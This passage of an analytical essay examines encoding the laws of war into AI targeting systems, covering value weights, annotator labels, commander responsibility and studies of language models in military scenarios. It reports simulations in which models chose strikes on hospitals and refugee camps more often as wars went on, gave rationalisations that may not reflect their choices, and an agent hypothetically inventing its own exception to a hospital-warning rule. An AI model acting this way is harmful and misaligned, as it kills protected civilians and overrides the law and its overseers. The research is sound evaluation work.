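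Avatars in the Pinocchio design also judge actions only by their consequences, so they never have to consider the argument that an action was unlikely to hurt anyone. That simplifies the design, but it doesn't suit the law on attack, under which commanders are judged by what they could reasonably have expected.

### Military necessity is not a general excuse

A commander who wants to break a rule of war will usually plead *military necessity*, meaning that the operation could not succeed otherwise. States already took military needs into account when they wrote the rules, so necessity excuses a departure only if the rule allows for it. Rules vary widely in how much departure they allow.

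| Rule | What military circumstances can excuse |
|---|---|
| Ordinary warning before an attack (Article 57) | Leaving out the warning, if circumstances do not permit one |
| Ban on attacking dams (Article 56) | An attack, if the dam meets the article's conditions for losing protection |
| Warning to a hospital (Article 19) | Nothing, according to Rao and Breitegger, though the time limit depends on the case |
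| Ban on attacking civilians (Article 51) | Nothing |

No fixed ranking of values could produce this table. An agent has to rank military success above the protection a warning gives to leave out an ordinary warning, but below it to insist on warning the hospital. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that designers could derive an acceptable ranking from court decisions, which often show which value a judge prefers. That may work in areas of law where the preferences are consistent, but in the law on attack the priority changes from one rule to the next.

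Now suppose the mortar in the courtyard is killing soldiers every few minutes and a warning would take an hour. An agent that reasons from the norm back to its values finds that the warning protects patients and the delay would let more soldiers be killed. If it ranks the soldiers first, it has an argument that defeats *Warning*, and it fires. On Bench-Capon and Modgil's account this is a justified violation, but the law counts it simply as a violation, because states had already settled which consideration comes first. According to Rao and Breitegger, the rule is meant to put the chance to stop the misuse and evacuate patients above tactical surprise.

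Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate exceptions with American law on police searches, which shows how far an exception for urgency can spread. The Fourth Amendment protects privacy, and searches normally need a warrant. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a car without a warrant because a car carrying contraband could be gone before police obtained one. Later decisions allowed searches of cars that were not about to disappear, in a commercial garage and at a police station, on the ground that people expect less privacy in a vehicle. The courts also set limits, for instance by protecting a car parked in a suspect's driveway. Judges made these changes in public and gave reasons, whereas an agent that created an urgency exception to the protection of hospitals during a battle would have nobody to set limits on it.

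Violating a rule is most tempting when the rule seems to serve no purpose. A warning before an attack on a hospital protects patients, and it also gives the attacker time to check the facts. If a thermal camera shows that the wards are empty, the warning seems pointless, but the patients may have moved to the basement, where the camera cannot detect them. An agent that has recorded patients' safety as the rule's only purpose would skip the warning and lose the chance to discover its mistake. A designer could add verification to the list of purposes, but the agent would still be relying on the list being complete.

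Whether an excuse works also depends on who has to accept it. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), which argues for bringing norms and argumentation into today's AI agents, gives the example of a man who speeds to get his partner to hospital to give birth. Everyone accepts this because they would want the same in his place. Enemies in a war are less likely to accept each other's excuses. Each side tends to find its own claims of necessity convincing, and if both could set a rule aside on that ground, neither could rely on the other to follow it.

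### Ranking compliance, or barring arguments

One reply is to make compliance with the law a value in its own right. Bench-Capon and Modgil do something similar in the fable, adding honesty as a value to support the duty to keep agreements. They stress that it must rank high, since there will normally be some other reason to break an agreement. If compliance with IHL ranks first, an argument from soldiers' lives can never defeat *Warning*. But then the agent can never justify breaking IHL, so the ranking has the same effect as a filter and is more complicated. If compliance ranks lower, the values above it can override the law.

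A more useful version separates compliance with the law from compliance with orders and ranks the law higher. Otherwise, two conflicting norms that both count as "compliance" would defeat each other and leave the agent deadlocked. The ranking matches the legal maxim that a rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority.

An agent can sometimes suspend the losing norm instead of abandoning it. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) first assumes that an agent with conflicting norms must drop some of them permanently, then considers agents that can ignore a norm temporarily. Suspending a norm is often the sensible solution in targeting. If the order is to silence the mortar by six o'clock and the warning runs until seven, the agent can set the order aside for an hour and return to it if the firing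 continues.

The other reply, which fits IHL better, is to restrict which arguments may defeat a norm. The system would let an argument attack a prohibition, or the arrow from it, only if the law recognises that argument as an exception. *Misuse* would qualify, because Article 19 provides for it, but "The mortar is killing our men" would not. The system would also need a separate list of exceptions for each rule, since an argument that excuses a missing warning at a depot must not do so at a hospital. New exceptions would have to come from states, not from the system's own past violations.

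The restriction need not apply to arguments for holding fire. Suppose a commander orders an agent to destroy a convoy, and the agent discovers that the trucks are full of prisoners. The agent should be free to argue that the value of their lives justifies disobeying the order, even if nobody foresaw the situation. Bench-Capon and Modgil's approach works as intended here, with little legal risk, because IHL does not require anyone to attack a convoy.

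Limiting the agent to a fixed list of exceptions keeps out good arguments along with bad ones, so the problem of the ambulance and the bollards returns. But the rules in question mostly forbid attacks, and an agent that follows one too rigidly will usually fail to fire when firing would have been better. Soldiers, and sometimes civilians, can die as a result. An agent in contact with its commander can report the problem, but neither of them has the authority to waive the hospital warning.

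### Does a targeting system need arguments?

Zurek and colleagues left argumentation out of their targeting model because of the fixed structure of the legal tests and the computational complexity of most argumentation systems. The first reason is sound for the exceptions that a treaty lists. Once the facts are settled, the whole hospital graph reduces to one line:

> *Target* stands if and only if misuse AND an unheeded warning AND a military objective

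A programmer can write this as an ordinary logical test, and it will always give the same answer as the graph.

The second reason is weaker. As evidence of complexity, Zurek and colleagues cite research on algorithms for finding preferred extensions. Finding them is hard in general because arguments can form loops, but the hospital graph has only seven arguments and no loops, so a computer can work through it almost instantly. Disputed evidence can create loops, as it did with the man on the hillside. Even then, a system that fires only when the case for attacking is complete does not have to list every extension. It can accept the arguments that no other argument attacks, work outwards from them, and hold fire if this never leads it to accept *Shoot*. This procedure is fast even in a large graph, and it errs only towards holding fire.

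Arguments also have a place in targeting decisions, which are made before the attack. Atkinson and Bench-Capon designed their scheme for practical reasoning to help agents decide what to do before they act. The warning under Article 19 even gives the other side a part in the decision. The hospital's managers may reply that the mortar team left last night, or that the drone footage shows the school next door. Nobody can list all such replies in advance. Rao and Breitegger also leave several practical questions open, including whom to warn, through which channel, and how to judge whether the warning has been obeyed.

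The one-line test includes "an unheeded warning" but gives no way to decide whether there has been one. Arguments help with that decision by letting the system record the allegation, the hospital's answer and the attacker's response, and apply the burden of proof if the dispute remains unresolved. *Agentifying Agentic AI* points out that argumentation works only if agents can produce the causal links between arguments and reason about what supports or refutes them. Software would have to recognise that "the footage is of the school" undermines *Misuse*, and someone on the staff may need to check that it has done so.

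In the targeting model, this reasoning belongs inside the distinction filter, because the treaties test is too crude for a rule whose exception has its own conditions. The filter would still return a yes or no to the rest of the system, and it would still use military advantage only where the definition of a military objective requires it. But a weapon that has lost contact with its users cannot receive a hospital's reply to a warning. It should treat every hospital as protected unless people determined before launch that the hospital had lost its protection and the weapon can detect whether the misuse has stopped.

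## Where the value judgements come from: annotators and language models

A program can check proportionality almost instantly once it has a number for the harm, but somebody has to decide how much a farmer's death or a burnt museum adds to that number. Zurek and colleagues call the evaluation functions (Φ) that produce these numbers the key technical and moral challenge of their targeting model.

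Φ can be a formula that calculates a score from facts such as the type of weapon and the number of soldiers, civilians and buildings in range. It can also be a regression that a programmer fits to people's scores for many example results, to predict the score they would give a new one. A commander could also score each attack personally, unless the weapon is out of contact.

### A formula written by experts

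The proportionality rule gives no weights to the harms it covers, so an expert has to supply them:

> harm = deaths + 0.2 × injuries + 0.05 × homes destroyed

The weights are invented, but a formula of this kind needs weights. With these, one death is as bad as five injuries or twenty destroyed homes. Any harm the expert leaves out has a weight of zero, so a strike that cuts off water to five hundred people without injuring anyone would count as harmless. Zurek and colleagues want their civilian value to cover health, well-being, possessions and infrastructure as well as life, which would require several more terms, each with its own weight.

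To account for a health worker's death being graver than a farmer's, the expert could give both deaths a weight of 1 and count the consequences separately. If the health worker is the only one in the district, the predicted result includes patients who will die untreated. If a thousand colleagues work nearby, the loss adds little beyond the death itself. The difference then comes from facts about the district. Giving the health worker's death a higher weight, such as 1.5, would make one civilian's life worth more than another's, which nothing in the wording of the proportionality rule supports.

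The museum is harder to value because its loss may seem serious even if it has no measurable effect on anyone's health or safety. The expert has to say directly how many injuries or homes a collection of paintings is worth.

### Scores learned from labels

Nobody has to choose the weights in a regression, because they are fitted to scores from annotators. Each annotator reads a description of a result, such as "the depot is destroyed, two farmers die and a school loses its roof", and gives it a number. Zurek and colleagues suggest collecting these scores with something like an existing online tool for democratic deliberation. They do not say whether the annotators should be military lawyers, officers or members of the public, although they recognise that such preferences vary with the person, the circumstances, culture and religion. Lawyers disagree widely about proportionality. The people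 who live near the targets, who have the most at stake, are probably the least likely to be asked for their scores.

A standard regression minimises squared error, so when annotators give the same result different scores, its best prediction is their average. Here three invented annotators score the harm of two results from 0 to 10.

| Annotator | One farmer killed | Museum destroyed, nobody hurt |
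|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 3 | 4 |

Two of the three annotators think the farmer's death is worse, but the museum's loss has the worse average score. If two strikes offer the same military advantage, the system will therefore kill the farmer to save the museum. This happens because annotator C uses more of the scale than the others. A designer could avoid the problem by asking annotators which of two results is worse and following the majority. With three or more results, however, the majorities can form a loop, in which the first is worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first.

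The labels also limit what the system can learn. If no annotator scored an attack on a water supply, the regression extrapolates from the results annotators did score, and the extrapolated score will look like any other.

### What people say they value in autonomous weapons

Nobody in these studies scored the results of attacks, but researchers have asked people which values matter in autonomous weapons. For *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) invited 33 experts and got usable answers from 12, including people from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, research, policy, industry and an NGO. In their scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers clearing bombs from a road. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away and identifies weapons aimed at the soldiers.

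The experts ranked five possible responses, along with a sixth option that none was acceptable. They then discussed the values involved and ranked the options again. The final order, from most to least acceptable, was:

1. Warn the soldiers and do nothing else.
2. Ask permission to attack.
3. Ask permission after facial recognition has identified the people as members of an opposing group with 99% confidence.
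4. Attack automatically after the same identification.
5. Attack automatically on the basis of the weapons alone.
6. None of these is acceptable.

Before the discussion, the fourth and fifth options were in the opposite order. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. One swap is weak evidence for that, because the study had 12 participants and no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion. Most participants said they had not changed their order, or had not meant to.

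The experts interpreted the same words differently, which matters to anyone collecting labels. A computer vision specialist thought 99% confidence was too uncertain and did not improve the system, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. If both had labelled training data, a regression would have averaged their opposite reactions to the same fact.

These judgements match IHL only loosely. The researchers' list of sixteen values included proportionality but not distinction, necessity or precaution, which participants added when asked what was missing. Participants marked proportionality as relevant, but the scenario mentions no bystanders, so there is no civilian harm to weigh. They may have meant something broader than the treaty rule. The ranking also doesn't separate lawful options from unlawful ones. The experts liked the automatic attack least, but the law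 would usually allow it if the identification is correct, because people aiming weapons at soldiers are normally lawful targets. The experts were mostly judging how far to trust a machine with the decision.

In a much larger study, *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024), 1,980 members of the Australian public designed two systems, a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs. Every feature had a price, and the budget covered at most about a quarter of the options. The researchers set this limit because people tend to call every value important when they can have everything.

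For the drone, 40% of participants paid for video recordings of bombings, 39% for an emergency communication system, 32% for extra battery power, 28% for human-assisted decisions and 26% for a geographical restriction. The researchers then used a statistical method to group participants who made similar choices.

| Share of participants | Chose human-assisted decisions | Chose emergency communication | Chose video recordings |
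|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0% | 28% | 42% |
| 23% | 42% | 100% | 34% |
| 19% | 99% | 0% | 38% |

The overall figure of 28% for human-assisted decisions does not represent any of these groups. More than half the participants spent nothing on the feature, and about a fifth nearly always bought it. A regression trained on everyone's choices would turn this split into a mild preference. The average for video recordings is much more informative because all three groups wanted them about equally often.

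Preferences also depended on the weapon. For the submarine, 31% of participants left the system fully autonomous, and 61% required it to ask permission only when it was less than 99% certain that it had found a mine. Of those who left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% still paid for human assistance on the drone. A score for "human control" learned from preferences about one weapon may therefore be wrong for another.

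Some of the participants' reasons closely resemble legal ones. One wanted human assistance "to ensure innocent victims are not targeted", and others wanted recordings that could settle disputes about targets or provide evidence of war crimes. But a budget lets participants trade legal safeguards for battery life. Nearly three quarters of them left out the geographical restriction, which can keep a weapon away from civilians. If the restriction is a feasible precaution that an attack requires, it is obligatory even when most participants leave it out. Neither study covered how much civilian harm a given military gain would justify, so neither could supply training data for Φ.

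### Judgement absorbed from text

A large language model's judgements about attacks come indirectly from its training, so nobody has to set a weight for a museum or ask an annotator for one. The model learns to predict text, which can include treaties and military manuals but also war film scripts and calls for revenge. Developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers.

Armed forces already use language models. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Shoker, a former head of geopolitics at OpenAI, and Dorsey, a professor of international law, write that such models helped to identify and prioritise targets in the American campaign in Iran. They also write that the safety tests AI companies run before selling a model do not cover international law or military decision support, and that human ratings vary with the raters' backgrounds. The problem of whose labels to use therefore remains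 when language models are used, and is harder to inspect.

In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested eight models with prompts that explicitly asked for violations of IHL. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most of the models refused more than 90% of the 322 prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98%. Some models also explained which rule the request would break, and Mavi and colleagues found that a standard safety prompt improved these explanations in most of them. Technical language and requests for code still exposed weaknesses.

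Every prompt asked for something unlawful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The prompts also spell out the violation, whereas a planner usually starts with a military problem and has to notice when one of the solutions is unlawful.

### Ninety simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in a simulated air war among six fictional countries. Oceana opens with missile and air strikes on its neighbour Eastland, and the other countries have to decide whether to mediate, posture or join in. In each run, a single model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, and a separate "world model" summarised the consequences after each turn. Each model completed 30 runs, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

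On every turn, each country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half the actions were non-violent. The other half were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The instructions that Drinkall prints told the models to act as if their decisions had real consequences for human lives, but did not mention the law.

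He measured the average number of civilian strikes and of dual-use strikes per run. He also assigned an expected number of deaths to each type of civilian or dual-use strike, then calculated the average expected deaths for the strikes a model selected and for the worst strike in each run.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
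| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA 3.1 was clearly the most dangerous of the three models. It was significantly more likely than the other two to strike a civilian target at least once in a run, and its worst strikes were deadlier than GPT-4o's. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance, and so could the differences in dual-use strikes. Region made little difference overall.

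Civilian strikes were a small part of what the models did. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns makes 252 actions, so even LLaMA 3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes would be only 1.4% of a full run. But the rule of distinction allows none, and a short test could easily miss strikes this rare. They also became more common as the war went on. At least one country struck a civilian target in 2.5% of early turns and 25.3% of late ones, and for LLaMA 3.1 the late figure was 47.3%. A fixed formula would give the same predicted result the same civilian score throughout the war.

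The list described the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm", so the models did not choose such strikes because they failed to recognise the targets. Removing five items from the list would have prevented every civilian strike in the experiment. GPT-4o is the clearest case, because it refused nearly all of the explicitly unlawful requests in the other test. A model that can refuse an illegal order evidently may still choose the same act when it is one option among thirty.

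The experiment may exaggerate the danger. Drinkall acknowledges that making half the actions strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he has no human players for comparison. His measures cover only part of the law. Dual-use targets may be lawful, and strikes on military targets have no expected deaths, so the experiment cannot test proportionality. He tested three models from 2024 and 2025, not newer models or the versions that armed forces adapt.

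### A test from 2026

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine leading models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The legal scenarios involve human shields, cultural sites, dual-use infrastructure and military targets beside protected buildings. Two legal measures are used. The *compliance score* is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendation respects, and the *constraint identification rate* is the share that the model correctly mentions before recommending anything. If four constraints apply and a model mentions three but respects only two, it scores 0.75 for identification and 0.5 for compliance.

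The best closed-source models largely stayed within the law, while small models designed for equipment in the field broke it in nearly 70% of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to fit on weaker hardware. This is a problem for an autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its users, since it would have to rely on a model that fits on board. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced violations considerably.

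A high compliance score means that a model agrees with the annotators. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario, and a different pair might well have judged proportionality differently. The test also leaves out the people who use the model. Shoker and Dorsey argue for evaluating the whole system, including the data, the interface, the operators and the pace of operations, because a model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when officers have seconds to check each of thousands of outputs.

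### Finding the faulty step

Suppose a system bombs the depot while the market is full, and investigators conclude that the attack was unlawful given the information the system had. The cameras may have missed the shoppers, or the system may have predicted too few deaths, put too little weight on those deaths, or applied the wrong test.

With an expert's formula, the investigators can check these in turn. If the record shows 200 people detected, 30 deaths predicted and a harm score of 3, the detector worked and the weight on deaths was only 0.1. They may disagree about whether that weight was too low, but they can change it, run the tests again and see whether the system would have held fire.

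A regression makes the last part harder. The record still contains the prediction and the score, so the investigators can tell that the fault lies in Φ, but a complex model may have no single weight for deaths that they can read. They can give it the same attack with ten deaths instead of thirty and see how the score changes. They can also check the labels, and may find that no annotator scored a strike near a crowd, or that one annotator gave every result a low number. Checking the labels is possible only if the developer has kept them and recorded who gave them.

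A language model that recommends the strike directly may produce no prediction or score to check. Drinkall's agents had to justify their actions in fewer than 30 words. He collected these reasons but left the analysis for later research, and he notes that language models are good at fluent rationalisation, so a plausible reason may not be what led to the strike. Investigators can rerun the scenario many times with small changes, which may reveal a tendency but not the step that went wrong. The two legal measures in *WARBENCH* help a little to locate the failure. A model that never mentions the rule on civilians may have failed to identify it as relevant, while one that states the rule and still recommends the strike has failed at a later stage.

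A designer can recover some of this by using the language model only for a smaller task, such as estimating how many people are in the market, and handling the scores and the tests in explicit code. Investigators could then compare the model's estimate with the video.

Explicit values contain mistakes too, as Drinkall's casualty figures show. He calculated each one by averaging the three deadliest events he found for that type of target. The hospital figure is 210 because one of its three events has a reported 471 deaths. With medians instead of averages, a hospital and a religious gathering would tie at 100. The main text lists a refugee camp at 86, but the appendix lists it at 64 and a school at 86. Readers can find this inconsistency by comparing the two tables and can recalculate the results with either value, but no such check can explain why LLaMA 3.1 became much more likely to attack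 civilians in the last five turns.

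## Whether passing the tests amounts to complying with the law

Finding the faulty step in a system shows why a strike went wrong, but not who, if anyone, broke the law. A system without faults leaves that question open too, because "the system complies with IHL" can mean any of three things:

- *Conformity*: every attack the system makes is one the law allows.
- *Application*: the system runs the law's own tests before it attacks.
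- *Compliance*: the people and states bound by the law have done what it requires of them.

A designer who encodes IHL is working on application and hopes to get conformity. Compliance can come apart from both.

| Case | Conformity | Application | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's automatic gun shoots down missiles in waters closed to civilians | Yes | No | Yes |
| A commander launches a tank-hunting drone without knowing what else could trigger it, and it happens to meet only tanks | Yes | Yes | No |
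| A well-tested drone hits a bus in circumstances that nobody could have foreseen | No | Yes | Yes |

The gun fires at anything heading for the ship fast enough. Its software contains no definition of a military objective and no proportionality test. Its attacks are lawful because people put it where only a missile is likely to match that description. According to the ICRC's 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons, armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or excluded. A weapon can therefore comply with the law even if its software encodes none of the law's rules.

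Suppose the drone in the second case carries the whole targeting model, every test works, and it destroys three tanks without harming a civilian. The ICRC would still call this an indiscriminate attack, because the commander broke the law at launch by activating the weapon without knowing whether anything other than military vehicles could trigger a strike. Better software would not have changed that unless the commander also knew how it behaved.

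The bus is the reverse case. The law does not make combatants strictly liable for harm to civilians, as Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department adviser, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). A commander who made a reasonable assessment before launching the drone has therefore complied with the law.

### What a commander must know before delegating a test

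States and armed groups can act only through people, so people have to determine whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC adds that even when engineers describe a weapon as "deciding" to fire, a person decided to launch it. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group on these weapons in Geneva, also said that IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

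If the duty passed to the machine along with the task, nobody would be bound by it, since a program cannot join a treaty or stand trial. A commander may rely on a program's casualty estimate much as on a staff officer's. But the officer also has duties under IHL and can answer for a careless estimate, whereas responsibility for the program's mistakes lies with the people who built it, approved it or chose to rely on it.

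Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, which affects when the commander has to judge whether it is lawful. If a drone can strike several times, each strike could be an attack, or the whole flight could be one. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, since by definition no human intervenes after that. On this view, the commander must establish at activation that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The tests the drone runs six hours later are a useful safeguard, but they cannot replace a judgement that was due before launch.

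To make that judgement, the commander must know what the sensors measure and how darkness, weather or jamming affects them. The commander must also know what else might match the target profile, how the system could malfunction, and how it reacts to deception. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, where someone who does not know whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser cannot judge how GPS spoofing or smoke screens will affect it.

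Before delegating the proportionality test to the system, a commander would also need to know which harms the civilian score includes, what value of *p* the system uses, and how unlikely a result must be before the system ignores it. Otherwise the commander may believe that a small risk of fire in a crowded market counted towards the verdict when the system had discarded it. The commander also needs test results for conditions like those expected in the operation, but does not need to understand every weight in a neural network.

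### How early people can make the judgement

Some would accept human judgement at the design stage as enough. Engineers and lawyers can spend months on a rule that a soldier would have to apply in seconds, and they can correct it before anyone gets hurt. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose fully autonomous weapons but concede the force of a related argument. When a weapon carries out a lawful attack, people have still chosen to program it and send it out, and it is hard to identify the moral difference between their choices and a soldier's choice to fire. Shany and Shereshevsky also report that some scholars would regard fully autonomous weapons as lawful, or even legally required, if the weapons followed the law at least as well as people do and someone remained accountable.

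The best argument on the other side is that a designer does not know the facts on which legality depends. Whether an object is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, which do not yet exist when the designer writes the code. The ICRC holds that the definitions of combatant and military objective call for judgements about context and values, which "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". In its example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is taking a direct part in hostilities, and loses his protection, if he means to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell the weapons for his own gain.

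The ICRC is also less confident than Wood that a machine can recognise surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle can look much like one about to aim it.

Other lawyers think the essential judgement is the one people make when they activate the weapon. Trumbull agrees that combatants cannot delegate their legal duties to machines, but he argues that uncertainty about the exact target, time and place does not by itself make an attack unlawful. Circumstances can change while a long-range missile is in the air, just as they can after an autonomous weapon is activated. Under a US Department of Defense directive, commanders and operators should be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Trumbull thinks they can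 often do so by choosing where, when and against what the weapon operates.

The ICRC agrees that the legal assessment has to come before activation, and differs from Trumbull mainly on how tight the limits must be. It would confine autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, in places without civilians, for a limited time, and with a human supervisor who can step in. Shany and Shereshevsky want the human involved later still, and define "meaningful human control" as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement.

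Judgement at the design stage alone is the hardest of these to reconcile with the treaty. Judgement at activation can be enough when the relevant facts are unlikely to change, as with a warship, which will almost certainly still be a warship six hours later. It is a much weaker basis for attacking a man in a town, who may be fighting when the weapon is activated and wounded five minutes later. A supervisor could notice that change, but only if the weapon stays in contact.

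### A limit on risk instead of certainty

Trumbull tests his view on an imaginary drone that loiters over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it. In trials, the drone recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for armoured vehicles. He admits that this seems unacceptable at first sight. In his example, the commander therefore sends the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and programs it to stay at least 500 feet from every school, where the buses are probably parked. In a built-up area, the commander also fits a smaller warhead. The commander still cannot predict which vehicle the drone will hit, but can be confident that it will not strike civilian objects or cause excessive harm.

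Invented numbers illustrate the effect. If 20 armoured vehicles and 40 school buses cross the area by day, the drone can be expected to attack 19.8 armoured vehicles and 4 buses, so about one strike in six hits a bus. If the night and the exclusion zones leave only two buses within reach, the expected number of buses hit falls to 0.2, or about one strike in a hundred. The drone's error rate is still 10%, but it encounters fewer buses.

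In effect, an attacker may use a weapon whose individual strikes are unpredictable if the chance of an unlawful strike is low enough at the chosen place and time. This threshold suits a law that judges commanders by reasonable expectations. But Trumbull does not specify how low the risk must be, and his precautions could create conditions in which the test figures no longer apply. If the drone was tested in daylight, nobody knows whether it still confuses only one bus in ten at night. An empty bus is still a civilian object, so attacking at night reduces the deaths from a mistake without making the bus a lawful target.

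The ICRC is stricter about systems that change their own behaviour after activation. Users can predict the behaviour of these systems, and of some complex swarms, only in terms of probabilities. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects, and concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It describes using any weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain as "tantamount to blind firing".

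That is a serious problem for the targeting model's division between an opaque part that perceives and scores and an explicit part that runs the tests. Explicit tests do not help a commander who cannot predict what the opaque part will classify as a tank. But the two positions are closer than they seem, because the ICRC would ban weapons whose effects people cannot *sufficiently* understand, predict and explain, and "sufficiently" also sets a threshold, though one expressed in words.

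### What each check can miss

A state that wants to show that its weapon and its commanders comply with the law can use several checks, each covering a different part of the problem.

*Statistical testing* works best on perception, because there is a right answer to compare with the system's. Testers can show the system thousands of vehicles and count its mistakes. To test predictions, they can collect the cases where the system forecast a 10% chance of civilian deaths and check whether deaths occurred in about one in ten. But they can compare the evaluation function Φ's scores only with scores given by people.

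Ruling out rare mistakes takes many trials. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that it mistakes fewer than one bus in a thousand for a tank, they would need about 3,000 trials with buses and no errors. To show that it mistakes fewer than one in ten thousand, they would need about 30,000. The result also applies only to buses like those in the trials. Trumbull's testers know about the bus problem because someone included buses in the tests. The drone might mistake fire engines for tanks even more often, and the enemy will try to create conditions that the testers left out.

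*Legal and formal checking* suits the explicit tests. Lawyers first compare each formula with the rule it is supposed to express. A program can then prove that the formulas have certain properties for every possible score, such as these:

- Raising an attack's military advantage, with the same harm, never turns it from proportionate to disproportionate.
- Adding an unlawful attack to the list never causes the system to reject a lawful one.
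- No attack whose target the system has labelled a civilian ever passes.

The first two properties would have exposed errors in the published proportionality and minimisation tests. This kind of proof covers all cases, including those that no tester would think of. But the last property concerns only the label, so a system can satisfy it and still kill a civilian whom its camera labelled a soldier. A proof also cannot establish that the value of *p* is defensible, or that the lawyers interpreted the treaty correctly when they chose the properties.

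*Weapon review* under Article 36 requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. At this stage, a state can refuse to field an opaque system at all. But the reviewers consider a type of weapon, not a particular attack. On the ICRC's reading, a weapon is not indiscriminate by nature if its users can comply with IHL in all normal or expected circumstances of its use. A drone that meets that standard for use in open desert may still be unlawful to use in a particular town on market day.

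A software update can also turn the reviewed weapon into a different one. An earlier negotiating draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provided for further review after modifications. But each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, told the Geneva group in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It added, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a review was thorough.

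Unlike the other checks, *records* concern a particular attack and can include the people behind it. To decide whether the commander complied, investigators need the system's own log, but they also need to know which test reports the commander had read, what limits he or she set on area and time, and why. In the case of the tank-hunting drone, the log would show three lawful targets and no failed tests. Only a record of the briefing could show that the commander did not know what else might trigger the drone.

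Records help only if they survive and someone independent can read them. A drone that dives into its target destroys its own memory, so it has to transmit the log first, and it cannot do that if it is out of contact. The state that launched the attack usually holds any records that survive.

### The freedom not to fire

A weapon could in principle pass all of these checks. Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow IHL better than soldiers do, but still object to them. Most critics claim that the weapons would break particular rules, but Shany and Shereshevsky argue from the structure of the law, which *permits* attacks on legitimate targets without requiring them. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can decide not to, while a machine programmed to attack whatever passes the tests will use force to the full extent that the law allows.

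Shany and Shereshevsky's main illustration comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He once had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire, partly because he saw him as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories, and Shany and Shereshevsky conclude from them that a person's role in a war does not fully determine his fate. As long as a human decides whether to fire, a lawful target may be spared for a reason that nobody planned.

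Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice itself, which they regard as part of human dignity whatever its motive. Their argument differs from the familiar claim that soldiers feel compassion and machines do not, which is open to the reply that soldiers also feel anger and sometimes kill civilians because of it. Shany and Shereshevsky find some legal support in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law, which they think could take precedence on questions that the drafters of IHL did not foresee.

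The targeting model behaves as they fear, because it holds fire only when no attack passes the tests. A commander can use the goals test to make it more restrained than the law requires, but has to define that restraint in advance, and no commander would set a threshold for a case like that of a soldier holding up his trousers as he runs.

The argument is strongest for infantry who can see their enemy and weaker for soldiers who fire from a distance. An artillery crew firing at coordinates 20 kilometres away has little chance to see anything that might prompt mercy, and Shany and Shereshevsky recognise that the contrast between soldier and machine is less clear when the soldier relies on coordinates from a remote command centre. If the machine really would kill fewer civilians, keeping the soldier's freedom to show mercy also means that some civilians die who would otherwise have lived. Shany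 and Shereshevsky think their position requires practical arguments of this kind to be stronger, but it does not show that they cannot succeed.

### Where the intergovernmental talks stand

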